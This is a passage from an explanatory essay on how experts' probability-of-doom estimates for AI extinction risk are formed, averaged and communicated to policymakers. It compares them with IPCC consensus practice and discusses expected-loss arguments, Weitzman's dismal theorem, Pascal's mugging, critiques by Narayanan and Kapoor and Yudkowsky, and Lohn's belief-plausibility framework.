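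The system has faults. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes that the framework has not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. As an example of overuse, Skea cites a sentence in the fifth assessment about emission pathways that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

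### A consensus process for AI researchers

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on part of the IPCC's role. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He thinks AI policy already has ways to produce evidence and one good way to summarise it, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries. What it lacks, he argues, is a process through which researchers work out what they agree on. (He wrote before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI.)

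He suggests three cheap trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and public debates with surveys before and after to see whether the arguments changed any attendees' minds. He would start with questions on which policymakers need technical help, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and which models a law should cover. The Biden administration, for example, required reports on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for danger.

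Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided to seek consensus by saying that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first. People who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure present systems, or on what research would reduce their uncertainty. That seems right, but it leaves the hardest question for later. He acknowledges that a search for consensus can play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

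### What AI researchers have signed

Researchers have already agreed on some statements about extreme risk by leaving out numbers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says in a single 22-word sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center kept the statement short to make it easier to voice such concerns, and wanted to show how many experts shared them.

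The Decoder reported that neither Meta nor Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, signed. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, respected many of the signatories but responded with a letter headed *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to reduce the risk, and that the rules they proposed would entrench their power.

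Even some signatories disagreed with what readers took the sentence to mean. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read it as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which are worth taking seriously but not panicking about. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

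Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that he presented this as the experts' uniform view and did not mention the deep divisions among them. Schneier's explanation suggests that the signatories were divided too.

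On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a more demanding statement, whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public firmly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the institute's newsletter. A later list from the institute shows 134,015 signatures. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures.

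The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the argument that followed. Ball thought enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which few people would gladly accept. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. He also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever, because his main objection was to the condition about proving safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed the organisers had added that condition to win over people like Ball.

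If Bommasani is right that AI has no process for forming a scientific consensus, then nobody could say with authority when the condition for lifting the ban had been met.

### When an average invents agreement

An average can hide disagreement, as can the wording of a short statement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial debates, the concerned group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10%, which is half of the concerned group's figure and more than eighty times the sceptics'. A minister who hears only "about 10%" could reasonably think that most experts share this moderate view.

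AI systems may already be giving people this impression. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the plainest question from the 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers.

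Part of this gap arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered once. His reliability figures imply that single answers from the models have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers'. The models' answers also mostly agreed on the cause, which was loss of control over AI in 88% of them.

Kauk doubts that the 241 models gave independent judgments. The models probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave.

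Some of the variation is harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave 7% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. This could mean that more capable models understand the danger better, but Kauk's data can't show whether they do. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date.

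An adviser who checks the minister's figure with three chatbots will therefore probably get an answer close to 10% each time, and may take this as confirmation. But the researchers' median answer to the same question was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%.

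## The case for putting worst cases first

A minister who hears "about 10%" from her adviser and again from a chatbot will probably remember the number and forget what it leaves out. Climate scientists Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made the same complaint about their own field in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers then anchor policymakers' thinking. They wrote that once governments accept the basic science, it is just as important for them to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus leaves out or plays down.

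Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, a range that left out any speeding up of ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica. The summary noted that the ice sheets might add more, but some journalists still reported that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 to 59 centimetres, a mistake that the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) corrected. In an interview with Peck (2007), Michael Oppenheimer, an IPCC lead author, said that officials also treated the range as complete. He expected opponents of climate policy to exploit any franker account of the uncertainty, but thought scientists should give one anyway.

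The article also draws a parallel with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss from the chemistry of gases. In 1985, researchers reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. The cause turned out to be reactions that most scientists had discounted years before and that were missing from nearly all their models.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC's work on physical science, and several colleagues objected in a letter to *Science*. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) reproduces the letter's opening, which accuses Oppenheimer's group of "several misleading statements". According to Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response*, they argued that the IPCC had openly said its authors could not agree on how much rapid ice loss might add. Oppenheimer's group replied that readers notice a number in a prominent table and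 often ignore the words that qualify it. Both sides agreed that the warning was in the report, but the journalists' mistakes suggest that printing it was not enough to prevent misunderstanding.

The argument is harder to apply to AI. Oppenheimer could ask the IPCC to move beyond consensus because governments already accepted that people were warming the planet. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about the dangers of future systems, so a minister might reasonably want to know first what they do agree on. But readers can anchor on a median p(doom) whether or not the basic science is settled.

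### "Cannot be excluded"

In *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, Socolow (2011), a Princeton engineer who advises policymakers, asked the IPCC to describe the worst outcomes vividly and to disclose its authors' disagreements. The paper appeared in a double issue of *Climatic Change* on how the IPCC handles uncertainty. Socolow took most of his evidence from the treatment of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

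The IPCC's 2007 assessment called a climate sensitivity between 2°C and 4.5°C "likely", which Socolow read as a 66% probability. If the other 34% divides evenly, there is a 17% chance that the sensitivity is above 4.5°C, which Socolow pointed out is the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. The IPCC wrote instead that values above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". Socolow compared this to the way a stock prospectus describes risks the company doesn't consider real.

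Socolow asked the IPCC's authors how they had chosen the phrase. Martin Manning, one of the leaders of the work, told him that some experts thought a sensitivity above 4.5°C "very unlikely", while others thought it very hard to pin down a probability at all. The 17% was therefore Socolow's inference, and the authors had never agreed on it. He then looked at eleven published estimates of the same probability. Five were between 3% and 9%, four between 22% and 28%, and the other two were 14% and 48%. The median is 14%, a figure that only one of the studies supports. Socolow would have preferred the IPCC to write that some authors thought the chance was 17% and others 5%, and to explain why.

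He wanted the IPCC to describe milder outcomes as well as disasters. He imagined a museum exhibit with two displays of the future, both with the same concentration of greenhouse gases. One would show fairly gentle changes in a world that had been lucky, and the other severe changes in a world that had not. He thought showing both would protect the IPCC from charges of scaremongering. An AI assessment could do the same with two accounts of equally capable systems, one in which alignment turns out to be easy and one in which it fails.

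### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for research into whether climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction. It cited studies which found that IPCC reports give too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more, relative to its likelihood. In the press release *Climate change* (2022), Luke Kemp called blindness to worst cases "naive risk-management at best and fatally foolish at worst".

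Their best example of what a median can hide is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The median outcome might be better than the warming it offsets, but the worst outcomes could be worse, because temperatures would rise abruptly if something interrupted the spraying. An adviser who compared only the medians would miss the main argument against the plan.

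They put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18% and attribute this figure to the IPCC's latest assessment, whose likely range is 2.5°C to 4°C. By Socolow's method, that range leaves only a 17% chance of anything above 4°C, so 18% for values above 4.5°C looks too high.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophes should be studied but denied that researchers neglect them. The highest-emission scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, account for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear can lead to cruel policies. Mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

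In response, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, conceded that emissions as high as those in the scenarios look unlikely. They argued that lower emissions could still end in catastrophe if the climate or human societies responded badly. They named five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

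$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

This is Froolow's chain in reverse, with a series of steps needed for survival, and the result is just as sensitive to the inputs. Nobody measured the 99%, and using 99.9% instead lowers the result to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to prevent survival, but high emissions do harm only through later layers. It shows that several small risks can add up, but it isn't evidence that the total is 5%.

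Other critics feared that talking about catastrophe would make it seem inevitable. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that there is no strong evidence for this effect, and that people can change both the probability and the consequences of extreme harm.

### How a small chance can dominate

The mathematical argument for attending to worst cases starts from expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes:

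$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i.$$

Here is an invented example in which losses grow much faster than probabilities shrink.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 9% | 20 | 1.8 |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 500 | 5.0 |

The median outcome is a loss of 1 unit, but the expected loss is 7.7 units, and about two-thirds of it comes from the outcome with a 1% chance. A government that prepared only for the median outcome would spend far too little.

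The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. Weitzman (2011) was defending an argument about fat tails, meaning distributions in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. Suppose the probability density of an outcome of size $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-(a+1)}$, while the damage rises in proportion to $x^b$. The contribution of the tail of outcomes is then proportional to

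$$\int_1^\infty x^b\, x^{-(a+1)}\,dx,$$

which is finite only if $b$ is less than $a$. If $a = 3$ and damage rises with the square of $x$, the expected loss is finite. If damage rises with the fourth power, it is infinite. Under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, the probabilities fall so fast that the expected loss is finite for every value of $b$.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how an infinite result could arise from assumptions that economists often make. He asked how much consumption society should give up today to gain one guaranteed extra unit in the future. If $c$ is future consumption as a multiple of today's and $y = \ln c$, the answer is

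$$\beta\,E[c^{-\eta}] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy.$$

Here $\beta$ reflects how much less we care about the future, $f$ is the probability density of $y$, and $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. The term $c^{-\eta}$ reflects the assumption that an extra unit of consumption is more valuable when people are poorer. If $\eta = 2$, halving their consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

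If $y$ has a normal distribution with a known variance, the integral is finite. Weitzman assumed that we don't know the variance and must estimate it from limited data. Averaging over the possible variances gives a fat-tailed distribution, in which $f(y)$ falls only as a power of $y$. As consumption approaches zero, $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially, faster than $f(y)$ shrinks, so the integral is infinite. This result is the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should sacrifice almost everything now to secure slightly more later. Weitzman avoided this by setting a minimum level of consumption that depends on the value society places on survival, but the sacrifice still grows without limit as that value does.

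William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who models climate policy, accepted that the choice of distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. He later stressed society's ability to apply new knowledge, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. If we can see a disaster coming and change course, the worst outcomes are less likely than a model without learning implies.

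In the same 2011 symposium as Weitzman and Nordhaus, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to treat the value of an extra unit of consumption as unlimited. With a limit, the expected loss is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck's point weakens the theorem but not the general case for precaution, which doesn't depend on an infinite loss. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to their formal expression.

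The theorem does not apply directly to extinction by AI. If extinction is a single event with probability $p$ and a finite loss $L$, the expected loss is the finite amount $pL$. Nothing on this scale is worse than extinction, so losses cannot keep growing faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected loss can still be enormous. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% means about 30 million.

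If extinction counted as an infinite loss, a 10% chance of it would be no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance, because both would have an infinite expected loss. A minister couldn't then use expected loss to choose between two policies unless one of them removed the risk completely.

### When wider uncertainty means more danger

Politicians often treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argue that it is a reason for more concern, provided that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. Their argument rests on a theorem called Jensen's inequality. If damage rises with the square of warming $T$, for example, then

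$$E[T^2] = (E[T])^2 + \text{Var}(T),$$

so greater variance means greater expected damage even if the mean warming stays the same.

If mean warming is 3°C, the expected damage is 9.25 units with a standard deviation of 0.5°C and 15.25 units with a standard deviation of 2.5°C. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' simulations, the same increase in standard deviation raised the chance of more than 5°C of warming from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of less than 2°C from 0.9% to 42.5%. Expected damage still rises, because the extra severe outcomes add more damage than the extra mild ones remove. The same effect applies to sea defences. If engineers expect the sea to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they must raise the defences by about a metre to keep the risk of flooding constant.

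The paper extends the argument to disagreement among experts. If experts disagree more about the probability of crossing a dangerous temperature but their mean estimate stays the same, more of them will give very high probabilities. That is true, but for a yes-or-no event such as extinction, greater disagreement doesn't increase the expected loss, because expected loss rises linearly with probability.

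If the minister hears only the median, more disagreement among experts is a reason for concern, because the median doesn't move when the most worried experts raise their estimates. If averaging is the right way to pool the estimates, the median may then be far too low.

### The risks that regulators tolerate

People who worry about AI often compare it with other dangerous technologies. US and European aviation regulators require that each failure condition that would destroy an airliner be expected to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident, which need not kill anyone, per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Christiano's 4% estimate for an irreversible loss of control over AI within a year is 400 times the nuclear benchmark.

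The comparison is closer for the lowest estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, is about one in 20,000 a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public. The superforecasters' estimate is within that limit when treated as a risk to one person.

But the same regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more intolerable if the chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. On the superforecasters' figures, extinction is a quarter as likely as that limit, but it would kill about 160 million times as many people. An adviser could therefore tell the minister that the danger is too high by ordinary safety standards without deciding whether 0.38%, 5% or 50% is right. This is a good reason to start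 with the severity of the outcome instead of a central estimate.

A critic can reply that engineers calculate an aircraft's chance of failure from tests of its parts and decades of accident records, while a p(doom) is a personal judgment. No regulator would accept an airline's guess that its planes have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, so it would be inconsistent to treat a researcher's guess of 5% as a measured failure rate.

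However, aircraft makers must show that their planes are safe before anyone may fly in them, so missing evidence counts against the maker. If AI companies had the same duty, they couldn't dismiss the 5% just because it is a guess. Lewandowsky and colleagues say this reversal of the burden of proof is part of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against possible harm even when its size is uncertain. They also report the standard objection that the principle gives no guidance when the precaution itself causes harm. For instance, slowing AI might delay new medicines, and a regulator would have to weigh any resulting deaths too.

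### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong, but nobody would be left to do this after an extinction. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) made a milder form of this argument when he criticised his colleagues' caution about ice sheets. He wrote that caution has its merits, but that scientists may regret their reticence "if it serves to lock in future disasters".

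When a loss is permanent, it can be worth giving something up to delay a decision. In the earlier example of a risk that is either 1% or 19%, finding out which was worth up to 2.5 units. A temporary delay that reveals the answer is therefore better than a permanent pause if the delay loses less than that. If Irving is right that the answer won't come in time, the delay isn't worthwhile.

Precautions can also do permanent harm. People who die of a disease during a pause in AI development don't benefit from a cure discovered later. Dean Ball fears a global body powerful enough to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and such a body might be very hard to dismantle. These losses are smaller than extinction, but an adviser who describes only what AI might do leaves them out.

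Some economists think we should not pretend to know the probabilities of extreme events. Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz told The Intercept that climate change is such a case. *Climate Endgame* mentions minimax, a rule that ranks policies by their worst possible outcomes and needs no probabilities. This rule may not be able to rank AI policies. If we keep developing AI, it could cause human extinction, but if we pause, humanity could also die out in a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If both policies have the same worst case, we have to ask which one makes it more likely.

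### Pascal's mugging at 1% and at 10%

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd results when the losses are large enough. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about it in 2009. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks the chance of this is tiny, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

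A campaigner could use the same trick with extinction. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it could outweigh almost any other concern. Policy would then favour whoever described the largest disaster. Lewandowsky and colleagues mention a similar objection to the precautionary principle, which on an extreme reading would ban any activity with the slightest chance of harm.

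The Pascal's mugging objection fails at probabilities of 1% or 10%. A 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. People insure their homes against fire, though the chance of one in any year is much less than 1%. Airliner safety rules show that even very small probabilities can justify action when engineers know what might break and can test it. Pascal should refuse the mugger because the mugger can double the promised reward without offering any new evidence. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" doesn't depend on how many people would die, so he wouldn't have to raise it if the world's population doubled.

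The objection is more serious for individual efforts to reduce the risk. The chance of extinction might be 10%, but one researcher's paper might lower it by only a billionth. Tsimerman's figure of eight million lives assumes that mathematicians can lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody has shown that they can. A government that can stop the largest training runs has far more influence, so its case for acting depends much less on tiny probabilities.

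A sceptic may still object that somebody made up the 10%, just as the mugger made up his promise. If so, the estimate needs better evidence, and a made-up figure of 50% would be no more convincing.

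## The case against giving a probability of doom

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ask how forecasters arrived at p(doom) before acting on it, as anyone would if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They object to basing laws on these numbers because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can't reasonably reject. If a government restricted the open release of AI models, for example, people who benefit from those models would lose some of that benefit to guard against a danger that many of them doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if people publish such forecasts or if companies use them. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that an event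 which can happen only once may still have a probability.

### Past cases, theory and track records

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

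A good theory can support a probability estimate for an event that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find their assumptions far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates. The brain comparison also doesn't address loss of control.

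That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants also gave written reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider ordinary speculation. One was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

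A record of accurate forecasts can be a reason to trust forecasters who can't explain their reasoning, but a good record on elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor add that normal scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one would score higher.

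This makes the problem look worse than it is. Their two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, and if all the events are that unlikely, about 1,000. A simpler check is to see what happens when someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events. If the 1% is right, the chance that none of them happens is

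$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%.$$

So we can find out whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but we can't use this method to check whether she exaggerates the risk from AI, because there aren't 300 events like it, which is the reference class problem again.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high, because people often become AI researchers out of a belief that AI can change the world, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters towards the top of their range. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the best answer under this rule is the mean of the range, which is also the right number to use for a single decision.

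Some critics of these estimates leave aside reasons why the numbers might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. Aviation regulators instead put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Forecasts can't settle which rule is right for AI.

### The number behind a refusal

A minister who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose again that a pause in AI development removes the risk but costs 6 units, and that a catastrophe would cost 100. If she wants to minimise the expected loss, she should pause when

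$$p \times 100 > 6, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 6\%.$$

If she doesn't pause, she is acting as though the risk were below 6%, whether or not she ever says so.

Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same reply. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They want governments to reject them and choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident about restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The reader is right, because their test excludes any costly precaution whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe, and so favours people who think the risk is low.

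The test does pick out some policies that almost everyone could support. After Hubinger's statement in September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay that did not respond directly to his figure, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They argued that alignment alone can't make AI safe. They said developers should also isolate and monitor their systems, organisations should use AI to defend against AI attacks, and power and water suppliers should plan how to recover from them. A minister could back all of these measures whether she put the risk at 0.1% or 10%. But the test wouldn't help her decide whether to halt the largest training runs, which is costly and makes sense only if the danger is substantial.

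Another argument for numbers is that they reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that people interpret the same number very differently, since they would only call someone a techno-optimist if that person's estimate was about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had only called herself a techno-optimist, nobody would have known that she thought the risk was as high as 15%.

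But numbers can mislead in the same way. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed respondents from the same sample examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead. Their estimates were about a million times lower. Specialists who work with probabilities would probably change their answers much less, but even an eightfold change would be as large as the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' median estimates of the chance of extinction by AI.

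### What the public hears

When a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of extinction at 20%, colleagues understand it as something like "unlikely, but far from impossible". Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that the public also assumes the number comes from a well-understood procedure, because rain forecasts, the odds of surviving an operation, election polls and most other probabilities they come across do. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, you would be angry to learn later that this was a guess, even a sincere one.

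Some reactions to Hubinger's statement support this. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that most non-technical people would take it for an expert estimate, and urged AI companies' staff to explain the dangers without a number. Both writers were giving their impressions of how other people think, and neither tested them on readers. Shendruk's article does show how easily the details of a forecast get lost, because it gives the deadline as 2030, while Hubinger had said within the next decade.

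Valentine suggests four other ways to answer, all with drawbacks:

| What the researcher does | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Explains that there are no good models and that experts disagree, then gives 20% as a forced guess | The explanation rarely survives quotation |
| Speaks of "a small but serious chance" | Her estimate is lost |
| Quotes the median from a survey | It isn't her own view |
| Declines to give a number but calls the risk far too high | Listeners learn very little |

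Writers who quote an estimate sometimes include the explanation that came with it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hinton's 10% together with Hinton's warning that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford, an economist and columnist, is more interested in why people make such forecasts, which is often to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, heavily advertised the predictions that came true, although his method didn't work especially well.

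Forecasts can also help people make decisions, but Harford warns that even an accurate one may not be enough. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about which machines would supply it. They could have forecast demand exactly and still missed the arrival of laptops and game consoles.

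Even if a minister knew that the risk of extinction was exactly 10%, she wouldn't know whether to protect power stations, prepare for engineered viruses or limit the training of new models. She would have some idea of how much to spend on the problem as a whole, though, which she couldn't get from a list of dangers.

### Objections from people who fear AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, but he wants people to stop exchanging p(doom)s. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the number to an astrological sign that people use to classify one another. Two people with the same number may have completely different ideas about how AI works. Most people have never practised giving probabilities, and he thinks that forcing vague intuitions into a number may distort them.

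His most important objection for policymakers is that the risk depends on what people do about it:

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\text{pause})\,P(\text{doom} \mid \text{pause}) + P(\text{no pause})\,P(\text{doom} \mid \text{no pause}).$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will pause AI development, and that the risk is 1% with a pause and 40% without one. Her p(doom) is then

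$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 4.9\%.$$

A researcher might put the probability of doom at "about 5%" only because they expect a pause in AI development. A minister who hears that number might decide that no pause is needed. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point about asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake.

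Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on the thread asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, to 1% or to nothing. He would have to bring back probabilities to answer them. Another commenter called it crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing an AI takeover, but said the most useful estimates assume a particular set of safeguards. With estimates like these, the minister could compare the 1% with the 40% and see how much a pause would reduce the risk.

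Neel Nanda once declined to tell an interviewer his p(doom), though he has publicly given a figure of 10% or more. He declined because he wasn't confident in his number and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes splitting p(doom) into several numbers. He argues that a single probability mixes randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as what is printed on its faces, and that ignorance is the larger problem with AI.

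Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two faces have no star, so at most four could have one. This gives 4/6, which he calls Plausibility, the degree to which the evidence leaves a star possible. If you assume that stars are as common on the unseen faces as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

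For AI, an expert would divide her view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$), which together add up to 1. Then

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

Very different views can produce the same probability:

| $[C, N, I]$ | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: $[1/6, 2/6, 3/6]$ | 17% | 67% | 33% |
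| $[0.25, 0.75, 0]$ | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$ | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance is like someone who has seen every face of a four-sided die and found one star. More research wouldn't change her 25% estimate, so a policymaker who trusts her can treat it as a known risk. The expert with 99.6% ignorance has almost no evidence either way. The next discovery could completely change her 25% estimate, so the policymaker should pay for research and shouldn't assume that catastrophe has been ruled out.

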